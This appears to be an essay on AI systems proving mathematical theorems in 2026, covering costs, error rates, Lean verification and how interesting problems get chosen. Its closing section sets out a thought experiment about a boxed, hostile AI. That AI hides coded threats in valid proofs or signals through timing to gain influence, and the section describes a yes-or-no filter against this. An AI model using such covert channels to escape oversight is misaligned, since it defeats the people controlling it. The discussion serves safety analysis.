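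Novelty is easiest to judge for famous problems, because many specialists already know the literature. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had generally believed to be true. An earlier published counterexample would probably not have escaped their notice for long. Novelty is harder to judge for obscure questions, where an agent is most likely to succeed, because nobody can say with confidence what is already known. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that many AI solutions had proved less original than they looked, but that Price's latest, from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, answered a question that leading mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

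### What a missed reference costs

A false theorem is usually worse than a redundant one, because other mathematicians may build on it, and everything they derive from it becomes doubtful. If a theorem is true but old, later work that uses it is safe, and the record can be corrected by adding a citation and changing a label. Forum participants did that for Problem 333 within hours. A second proof may even be worth having, as with Problem 281. On this view, a proof checker guards against the more serious mistake and leaves people to deal with redundancy.

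Missing an earlier reference is the less serious mistake, but it still does harm. The original author loses credit, which matters in a profession where people get jobs and prizes for being first. Readers get an inflated idea of what AI systems can do, as they did from Weil's post. Someone also has to search the literature. Feng and colleagues complain that claims about AI accelerating science tend to count the quick successes and leave out the time people spend checking output, including hours in the library looking for possible plagiarism. One missed reference is a small problem, but comparing hundreds of new proofs with the literature could be more work than a few volunteers like KoishiChan can manage.

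How much a rediscovery matters also depends on what the agent was asked to do. A mathematician who needs a lemma for her own paper loses little if the agent's proof was already published, because she can cite the earlier publication. But when she has asked the agent for a new result, a rediscovery is a failure, even though the kernel accepts the proof.

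## Open problems in 2026: success rates, costs and unchecked proofs

When an AI system settles a famous problem, people want to know whether the proof is correct, how much it cost, and how many attempts failed. They seldom doubt that the result is new. People outside the companies can answer those three questions much better for some of the AI results of 2026 than for others.

### The unit distance conjecture

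In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A grid with spacing 1/5 gives about 6n, because each point away from the edges has twelve others at distance 1, such as the one 5 steps to the right and the one 3 steps across and 4 up.

Erdős chose the distance more carefully and got n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement can keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. Most experts believed him, although the best proven upper limit, from 1984, was about n^(4/3).

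On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of n points, with n arbitrarily large, that have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that 0.014 works. The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had been testing it on a collection of Erdős problems.

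The construction generalizes Erdős's grid. Grid points correspond to Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with the integers of larger number systems, called number fields. The integers of the fields it used behave like the points of a grid in many dimensions, and projecting this grid onto the plane keeps its points distinct. Some steps in the grid have length 1 in every coordinate, so they still have length 1 after the projection.

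Suppose a grid with f coordinates has about Aᶠ points, and a typical point has about Bᶠ others at distance 1, where A and B are fixed numbers greater than 1. Then the number of points, n, is about Aᶠ, and the number of pairs at distance 1 is about half of n × Bᶠ, or half of n^(1 + log B / log A). Adding coordinates increases n without changing the exponent, so the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

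The hard part is finding fields with ever more coordinates for which A and B stay fixed. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains that number theorists already knew how to build suitable fields, through work by Golod and Shafarevich. In the same paper, Sawin explains why extending Erdős's grid in the obvious way had not led people to this construction. Taking more and more points from one number field gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field you choose, so there is no hint that a sequence of different fields would do better.

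### How nine mathematicians checked it

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who were by then at OpenAI, asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory. Litt writes that he soon convinced himself it was correct. He and eight others, among them Bloom, Gowers and Sawin, then published a shorter version with their own comments. Sawin had noticed that one prime number was enough where the model had used many. Their version gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture because any positive δ does.

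Not all of the nine checked every step. Gowers writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory for a detailed assessment. Victor Wang thinks that the checking went smoothly because the complete argument fits into a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to go through the details of a slightly longer one. Prose checking worked well here because the problem was famous, the proof was short and experts wanted to read it, but few AI-written proofs will have all three advantages.

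Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warns that the result does not show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. She also believes the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves in the same amount of time, but nobody had a reason to bring them together to look for one.

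*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later run on this problem by a different system, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central architecture. The team already knew from OpenAI's announcement that the problem could be solved, so the run is weak evidence about how often such searches succeed on unsolved problems.

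### Eighteen pages and 1.2 million lines

The model's prose proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI, a later formalization in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof depends on a deep theorem that Mathlib did not contain. A paper can cite such a theorem in a sentence, but the people formalizing the proof had to derive the theorem from first principles.

De Bruijn observed that formal proofs are longer than ordinary ones by a fairly stable factor, and this may still hold. But the paper is only 18 pages long because most of its argument is in other people's books and papers, so multiplying its length by that factor would underestimate the length of a formal proof.

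The formalizations in *LeanMarathon* were far smaller, at about 27,000 lines for seven main theorems from two papers. Its developers say their approach depends on a sufficiently complete Lean library. Most of the difference between the two projects therefore probably comes from how much of each field Mathlib already covered, rather than from how hard the new ideas were.

Even with a good library, a research paper is hard to formalize because changing one definition can break distant proofs. LeanMarathon keeps the whole project in one file, called a blueprint. One agent drafts the blueprint, giving each lemma a formal statement, a prose proof and a `sorry`. Another agent compares the main theorems with the paper and can report a mismatch but cannot edit anything. This comparison happens early because work towards a misformalized theorem is wasted. Other agents then prove the lemmas in parallel,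 each confined to its own part of the file, while a further agent repairs faults that affect several lemmas. An automatic check rejects any change that makes the lemma dependencies in the prose differ from those in the Lean code.

People need to formalize missing background only once. If someone adds a deep theorem to Mathlib, later proofs can cite it in a line.

### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

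OpenAI did not say in its May announcement how many other Erdős problems its model had tried and failed to solve. Tao's complaint about unpublished failures applied here. In a 2026 lecture, he also objected that announcements often leave out the costs and how much people helped. Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid these faults by choosing the problems and setting the budget in advance, and by reporting every result.

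Bloom selected the 68 conjectures as the most interesting and apparently difficult ones still open. Each had to be hard enough that a person who solved it could publish the solution in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had so far solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 working hours. It could use Lean, a computer algebra system and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Only a proof or disproof that passed Comparator counted.

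A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of Bloom's 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. AlphaProof Nexus had a similar success rate, solving nine of 353, but its team used whatever problems volunteers had formalized, while Bloom deliberately picked hard ones.

Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Counting these, Astra solved five problems at least once:

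| Problem | Question | Answer | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all the subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least some fixed multiple of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colors even if it is extremely close to needing only two? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Must the sums of pairs from any n whole numbers have far more than log n different prime factors between them? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
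| 548 | Must a graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can the largest graph that avoids some fixed pattern grow at any rate n^α, where α is a fraction from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 goes back to 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. It asks how small the largest member of a set of n positive whole numbers can be if every subset has a different sum. Powers of two such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Before Astra, the best known sets had a largest member of about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that one can replace 0.22 with any positive number, however small, if n is large enough, but the proof does not give a value of n that is sufficient.

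### What a solved problem costs

At $300 an attempt, trying all 68 conjectures costs about $20,400, or roughly $10,000 for each of the two solutions. The successful attempts cost $218 and $247, so quoting only those figures would understate the cost of a solution by a factor of more than 40.

The true cost was higher still. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the attempts that hit the limit actually cost $545 to $572 each, which puts the whole run at around $37,000. They corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the actual prices. That excluded a disproof of Problem 1, which Astra had found in the same run for $405. Including that disproof, the run produced three solutions at about $12,000 each.

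All the attempts cost over $220,000, or $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The 14 successful attempts in the table cost less than $4,600 combined, about 2% of the total. Much of the rest presumably went to Astra's 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures, none of which it solved.

The $44,000 is not a forecast of what the next solution will cost, because Epoch AI spent part of the money on solving the same problems again to see how much the results varied. But more than $180,000 of extra attempts added only Problems 548 and 571 to those Astra had solved in the first run. Astra solved each of these two in only one of three attempts, so a single failure on a problem is weak evidence that the model can't solve it. That leaves little evidence for deciding whether to pay for another attempt, though for most of the problems Astra failed to solve, the next attempt failed too.

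The scores also reflect how hard a result is to formalize. The unit distance disproof would almost certainly have failed this test, because $300 would not have paid for a million lines of Lean. But none of these costs include the time Bloom spent choosing the problems and working out what the proofs mean.

A few weeks later, the 3% looked low as a measure of what AI could do without those limits. By 29 October, Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, including Astra's five. Many of the other 12 solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

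### From ten results to 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had started publishing in batches over the summer. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results on long-standing open problems, all found by an internal version of Astra. The company's statement, quoted by the newsletter thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. This seems to mean $2,000 for all ten, although Willison (2026) took it as the limit for each. Either way, the figure covers only successes, and Willison remarked that there was no news of how many problems the same money had been spent on without a solution. Epoch AI's figures show how much difference including failed attempts can make to the cost.

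The October release was much larger and did include the number of problems attempted. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it judged significant. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American.

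Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%. This is not a success rate like Epoch AI's, because a family may cover several problems or only part of one, and OpenAI chose both the problems and which results to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Others could then see which kinds of problem the model fails on and try other systems on them.

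Some of the claims would be major results if they are correct. They include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems, and of a weak version of the Riemann hypothesis. But OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data, not polished papers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization.

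### The first corrections

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two relied on a construction that the error also invalidated. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the changes included repairing proofs, correcting claims and fixing an outdated citation. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, whereas Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it discovered the problems in an internal audit.

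These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release. The share with errors is probably higher, since few experts had read anything in detail by then. In late November Infobae still reported three withdrawals and a formalized share of about 42%. Sutherland expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries mainly about the part that Lean has not checked.

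The reported counts do not separate formalized from unformalized results, so their error rates cannot be compared. Lean's kernel rejects an argument broken by a wrong sign, so the faulty proof is very unlikely to have had a complete formalization. Lean would also have exposed the gap in the two dependent manuscripts. Some of the other 14 revisions could have been necessary even with a formal proof, because Lean does not detect an outdated citation or a hypothesis missing from the prose version of a statement.

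Alex Townsend of Cornell was not surprised that an error had spread from one manuscript to others, and he thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. He seems right. The company had enough computing power to attempt thousands of problems, and waiting some weeks to release the unverified results would have harmed other mathematicians little. Because it published everything together, they had to find out for themselves which results they could rely on.

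Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which experts grade AI-written prose proofs as a journal would. In its second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. At that rate, the October manuscripts would require more than 1,400 referee reports, and reviewing just one manuscript from each family would still require over 700. Formal proofs would shorten the job, but someone would still have to compare each Lean statement with the claim in the paper.

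Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts in his own field. Infobae reports that he found seven of them relevant and that only one of those seven had a Lean proof. If his sample is typical, the 42% figure overstates how much Lean helps in the areas experts care about, but seven manuscripts are too few to tell.

The writing is also uneven. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, whereas Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he read were better at citing other authors. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in The Conversation that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favorite problems. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that she also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one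 of the prominent results, and its reply described the result as a serious hallucination. The result may still be correct. One of the two models must be mistaken, and a reader who cannot follow the proof cannot tell which, so asking another language model is no substitute for checking the proof with a kernel.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

Mathematicians were already wary of OpenAI's announcements. On 8 September the company had said that a model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to OpenAI, the solution took about 88 hours to develop and 17 hours to formalize and verify.

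Elapsed time is a poor measure of cost when many agents work in parallel. This effort took seventeen hours, compared with the sixteen years between Hales's announcement of his proof of the Kepler conjecture and its formal verification. But the Indian Express reports that the seventeen-hour effort used a large swarm of agents and, reportedly, millions of dollars' worth of computing, whereas single agents produced the October results.

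In a statement signed by more than 8,000 people, mathematicians complained that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, leaving no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had gained access to their data, used their ideas and spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denied the allegations.

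Outside reviewers have not yet settled the claim. Mint called it a proposed solution in October, and at the end of November Infobae described it as a controversial solution to one case of the problem. A sound formal proof should make such a review much shorter, because reviewers could concentrate on whether the Lean statement and its definitions express the prize problem. But much of the public argument is about haste and credit, which a proof checker cannot resolve.

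### The advisory group's recommendations

The dispute led to an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. On 29 September it published recommendations for companies that release AI-generated mathematics. According to Infobae, the panel said companies should be more open about how they got their results, including which model they used.

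OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice for the October release. It published rules for revising and citing the manuscripts, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and the number of problems attempted. The last two address complaints Tao had made about earlier announcements. However, International Business Times notes that OpenAI did not name the model or publish the prompts. Without that information, nobody outside the company can repeat the runs or judge how much the prompts' wording helped the model.

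The group has not endorsed the findings. It called the release the start of a process in which people still need time to understand the work and fit it into existing mathematics, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences to help with this. The Association for Human Mathematics called the publication of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power, not scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

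### How much the results have depended on Lean

Experts accepted the year's most celebrated result, the unit distance disproof, because they had read it. Its formalization, 1.2 million lines of Lean, came later. For OpenAI's ten summer results, people worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalized them. Lean can still catch a mistake at that stage, but it played no part in finding the proofs. Readers had no Lean check at all for more than half of the main results in the October release.

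By contrast, Lean accepted the proofs of the five problems that Astra solved for Epoch AI before any mathematician had understood them. Adamczewski and Bloom write that the formalization gives confidence that the proofs are correct, although people have not yet properly understood them. Bloom has since written informal explanations of all five. He recast the argument for Problem 1 in terms of lattices because he found that more natural, much as the nine mathematicians had reworked the unit distance proof.

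These are significant theorems, and for a time almost the only reason to believe them was that the kernel and Comparator had accepted their proofs. Epoch AI announced them on 1 September, two weeks before Lean's developers fixed three more soundness faults. Nothing suggests that any of the five proofs relied on one of these faults, and Bloom had to follow the arguments to explain them. Still, rechecking the proofs with the repaired kernel would cost very little compared with the $220,000 spent on the search.

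## How much choice the agents have had, and what a checker cannot rank

People chose the questions in nearly all of these cases. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's test, and OpenAI picked the roughly 4,000 problems behind its October manuscripts. The agents could use any method, but an open-ended mandate can also let an agent choose what to prove. The agent then needs some way to tell which theorems are worthwhile, and Lean can't provide one because it accepts any theorem with a valid proof.

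### Answering other people's questions

The most famous AI result so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis says that certain points where a function called zeta equals zero all lie on one line. It implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from the usual estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the work took about six weeks. Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and he acknowledges that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. But the goal was fixed from the start, since Mathlib already contained the formal statement.

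Giving an agent a list of problems adds to its work but hardly gives it any more choice about what to work on. AlphaProof Nexus attempted all 353 of its Erdős statements under the same limit. It solved nine, but it did not choose to work on those nine over the others.

Sometimes an agent decides how much of a question to answer. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic reported in August. An employee with no training in mathematics told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at proving the hypothesis, and made none of the mathematical decisions. Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line, compared with about 42%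 in the best earlier result. Nobody had asked for this theorem, but its value was easy to see because the hypothesis is that all of these zeros lie on the line.

People also set the targets for the other celebrated results, often long before. Erdős posed the unit distance problem in 1946, and the Clay Mathematics Institute chose the Navier–Stokes problem for its prize in 2000. These results are strong evidence that agents can choose their own methods well, but much weaker evidence about how well they would choose their own questions.

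### Leaving a blank in the theorem

A person can also leave part of the theorem for an agent to fill in. Tsoukalas and colleagues did this for anchored gradient descent-ascent, an algorithm for problems in which one variable is chosen to minimize a quantity and another to maximize it.

Suppose we want to choose x to minimize the product xy and y to maximize it. The solution is x = y = 0. The plain version of the algorithm, with step size η, replaces x with x − ηy and y with y + ηx. This multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η² at every step, so the algorithm spirals away from the solution. Anchoring adds a pull back towards the starting point that weakens over time.

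The anchored version's convergence rate depends on its schedule of step sizes. Earlier researchers had proved a rate slower than 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The team wanted a proof of the full 1/t rate, at which doubling the number of steps halves the bound on the error. They fixed the algorithm and the target rate but let the agent search for a schedule and a proof together, and it found both. The agent's proof follows the algorithm from one step to the next, whereas earlier work had approximated it with a differential equation.

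The agent had some choice over its goal here, since the schedule is part of the theorem's statement. But it did not have to judge whether a schedule was interesting. The team had already decided that a faster rate would be worth having, so a schedule could be judged by whether it achieved that rate.

People can also leave an AI too little to decide. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026) describes an open question about how many steps a different algorithm needs. The researchers reduced the question to an inequality containing an exponent α, and a proof with α = 1 would have settled it. ChatGPT Pro proved the inequality with α = 3/4, after several rounds in which the researchers pointed out errors and suggested new directions. Ignoring constants, that result guarantees an error of 1/1,000 after 10,000 steps, compared with 1,000 steps for α = 1.

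The inequality then turned out to be false for any α above 0.753, so ChatGPT had come close to the best possible answer to the problem it was given. The obstacle had been the researchers' own reduction. They next gave AI the original question, and the paper's title states the outcome.

### Letting the agent choose the question

Gusev and Bernal Neira left much more choice to their agents. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a short description of a topic or a whole field, and access to papers and computing tools. They told the agents to make real, correct and useful progress and not to stop, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written a large collection of notes, paper-length drafts and some formal proofs, covering five areas across optimization and the physical sciences.

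The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate a full review would take them months. The agents were evidently able to find questions to work on, but nobody yet knows how many were worth answering.

The agents could not have used Lean to choose which questions to pursue, because it accepts any correct proof, however trivial. It would accept 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 3 = 5 and every other such sum. *Automated Theorem Generation in First-Order Logic by Construction from Triangular Standard Contradictions* (2026) presents a systematic way to construct logically valid theorems and treats their usefulness or interest as a separate problem. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) argues from an idealized model that a system cannot generate valuable mathematics without also generating trivia. If that is right, the valuable results have to be separated from the trivial ones.

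### How programs have measured interest

Douglas Lenat's program AM, an early attempt from the 1970s, kept a list of possible tasks, scored each one using rules Lenat had written, and worked on the task with the highest score. One rule was to look at extreme cases. When AM applied this rule to the divisors of whole numbers, it arrived at the primes, which have exactly two divisors. But the rules reflected Lenat's own idea of what was worth pursuing, and AM made little progress beyond the elementary mathematics they suited.

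Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, had the narrower task of proposing inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, which are networks of points and connecting lines. In its best-known method, Graffiti kept a conjecture only if it held for every graph in the program's collection and, for at least one of those graphs, gave a tighter bound than every conjecture already kept. So if Graffiti already had the conjecture that some quantity is at most n, it would discard the conjecture that the same quantity is at most n + 1.

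A program can compute this measure without any notion of taste, and it has produced conjectures that people took seriously. One, from 1996, bounds the largest number of end points that a spanning tree can have. A spanning tree connects all the points of a graph without forming a loop. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that AlphaProof Nexus proved this conjecture, and they see an opportunity to connect programs that make conjectures with programs that prove them.

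Newer systems use language models to write the conjectures, and often count a statement as interesting if it is hard to prove automatically. This criterion can fail badly. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a filter that rejects a statement as trivial if any of a set of Lean's automatic tactics can prove it. The filter rejected "the sum of four even numbers is even" but passed "the sum of n even numbers is even" and "n is even if and only if 2 divides n", the second of which is little more than the definition of an even number. The paper counts both passes as correct.

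The statement about n even numbers probably passed because its proof needs induction, not because any mathematician would want to know it. A conjecture generator rewarded for passing this filter could go on to sums of n multiples of 3, then 4, then 5, and collect a reward each time.

*LeanConjecturer* (2025) checks that a statement is not already in Mathlib and counts it as potentially non-trivial if a single automatic tactic fails to prove it. No tactic can prove a false statement, so "every odd number greater than 1 is prime" would pass. The paper acknowledges that false statements may get through. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes testing each conjecture in a computer algebra program and returning any counterexample to the language model. This removes many false conjectures, but not true ones that are dull.

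Researchers have also tried to learn the measure instead of writing it by hand, as in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025). *Flood and Harvest* mentions work that links interest to compression, where an idea is interesting, roughly, if it lets you describe what you know more briefly. These measures are more promising than testing whether one tactic fails. But a measure learned from existing mathematics may favour whatever resembles it, and resemblance is a poor guide to a new field.

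Specialists also know things about a problem that its formal statement does not contain, such as which of the cases it covers matter most. In July 2026 Alpöge, working with Claude, announced the three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which also disproves it in every higher dimension. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, points out that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which remains open.

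### Definitions and theories

A definition is neither true nor false, so a checker can do even less to assess one. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), a good new framework will appear naturally in various branches of mathematics, and other mathematicians will adopt it. This can take years, and no program can determine in advance whether it will happen.

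François Charton of Axiom told Physics World in May that theory building was "completely out of reach right now". He said models could supply examples or surprising relations, but the breakthrough still depended on the mathematician. One of AM's aims was to get a machine to invent concepts that its designers did not specify. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) also regards this as an unresolved challenge.

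Charton's assessment may already be out of date. Liu's notes from November describe how an agent system called Pharos created a framework to unify two problems. Whether the framework matters will depend on what other people do with it.

### What the AI co-mathematician leaves to its user

Google DeepMind built a system that deliberately leaves the choice of aim to a person. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of Gemini-based agents that write ordinary prose and code, not Lean proofs. In its example, a mathematician wants to know how large a sofa can be and still get round both left-hand and right-hand corners. A coordinating agent asks which version of the problem to work on and what sort of bound would count as success. It then drafts a research question and goals, and the other agents start only when the mathematician has approved them. If a computer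 search becomes too slow, the coordinating agent asks for a better idea.

The system leaves its user more to do than choose the problem. Marc Lackenby gave it an open question about groups from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of unsolved problems. One agent wrote a proof, and another rejected it after finding a flaw. Lackenby read the rejected proof anyway, saw a "really, really clever proof strategy" in it, and realized he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof. He thinks it works best for users who know the area, and he questioned the point of having it solve a problem he knew nothing about.

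Zheng and colleagues write that current models are far behind people in deciding what to do when they meet an unexpected difficulty. They also say that AI reviewers are good at catching algebraic slips and missing citations but cannot judge a paper's elegance, depth or significance. For benchmark tests, the team removed the opening conversation and gave the system the single fixed goal of solving the problem. The score therefore covers only the work done after someone has chosen a question.

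### When nobody has read the proof

Readers' attention becomes scarce when agents write faster than people can read. Zheng and colleagues note that a system can produce a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may need days to verify it. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, in which 46% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Gusev and Bernal Neira also report Tao's view that the bottleneck in mathematics is moving from finding arguments to verifying them, explaining them and getting the community to accept them.

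Lean can do much of the verifying, even for very long proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines, and Alpöge did not write it up as a conventional paper. A day after he released it, the Lean and Mathlib communities said in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" it was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

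Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the code as too much for any human to digest, and Techno-Science reports that Alpöge himself does not yet understand all the arguments. Mathematicians now have very good reason to believe the hypothesis is true, but they still have little idea why.

David Bessis, a former mathematician who now writes about the subject, had raised this worry in the spring. According to Physics World, he argued that people cannot always follow a proof that Lean can verify, and so may lose the insight a new proof usually gives them. Such insight can be worth more than the theorem. Andrew Wiles won the Abel Prize for both his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the tools he invented for it. Someone would have to search 175,187 files to find any comparable tools in the Riemann proof.

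Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest using formal checking to decide which proofs merit human review. This would save a lot of reading, but it would also have excluded the flawed proof that Lackenby found useful. Formal checking is therefore better for deciding which proofs to rely on than which to read.

AI systems can also help write explanations. Charton expects them to translate Lean proofs back into sketches and prose mathematicians can engage with. *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (2026) already gives a prose version of the optimization proof for readability. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the Riemann proof. The kernel does not check these explanations, so they could misdescribe the argument, but a reader who doubts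 a step can look for it in the Lean code.

Someone still has to read the explanation. Liu, who helps build proving agents, thinks people who understand an AI-assisted solution and explain it to others contribute more to human understanding than those who obtain the solution, and far more than those who build the tools.

The strongest argument for opaque proofs is that people can use a theorem without understanding why it is true. Number theorists have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof of the hypothesis would make all of them unconditional, even if nobody read it.

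Mathematicians are already building on OpenAI's October results in Lean. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several examples. In one, Murphy used a result about the zeros of the zeta function in further proofs about class numbers, which measure how badly unique factorization fails in certain number systems. In another, Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam independently extended a bound on the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply matrices from the complex numbers to arbitrary fields. Someone, or an AI system, presumably had to work out which steps of the proof relied on the complex numbers, rather than just cite OpenAI's theorem.

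## Whether a checkable result makes a broad mandate safe

If mathematicians can rely on a theorem whose proof nobody has read, perhaps nobody needs to watch the agent that finds the proof either. This argument has four premises:

1. The agent affects the world only through the proof it delivers.
2. The checker rejects wrong proofs, even from an author who is trying to get one accepted.
3. The formal statement says what the person who asked the question intended.
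4. A true theorem does no harm.

The soundness bugs of 2026 and the misformalized statements in Formal Conjectures show that checkers and formal statements sometimes fail. Lean's developers and users know how to make such failures rarer, but even a perfect kernel would not prevent side effects or harmful theorems.

### An AI that may output only proofs

People discussed this arrangement long before any AI could prove an interesting theorem. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI safety researcher, imagined a genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists combined and wants to destroy civilization. The genie is in a bottle, and everything it says must pass through a filter that the bottle's owner controls. If she wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, she can set the filter to block everything except a valid proof.

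Christiano pointed out that a valid proof can still contain a coded threat that tricks its reader into giving the genie more influence. Any theorem has many proofs, and a filter that tests only validity lets the genie choose among them. The companion post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* makes the same point about a quarantined AI, which can influence people by choosing which solution to give them when a problem has several.

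Christiano's remedy was a filter that reports only whether the genie has supplied a valid proof. It always reports after exactly ten minutes, so that the genie can't send a message through its timing. The owner can then recover a whole proof from yes-or-no answers. Suppose proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the only proof with three digits or fewer is 101. She asks for proofs of length 1 (no), 2 (no) and 3 (yes). Then she asks for a three-digit proof that starts with 0 (no), with 10 (yes) and with 100 (no), which leaves 101. She puts each question to a new genie, which she frees if the answer is yes and destroys if it is no. She ends up with the shortest proof the genies could find, and no genie chose it. Christiano estimated that a cleverer version would need only about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion.

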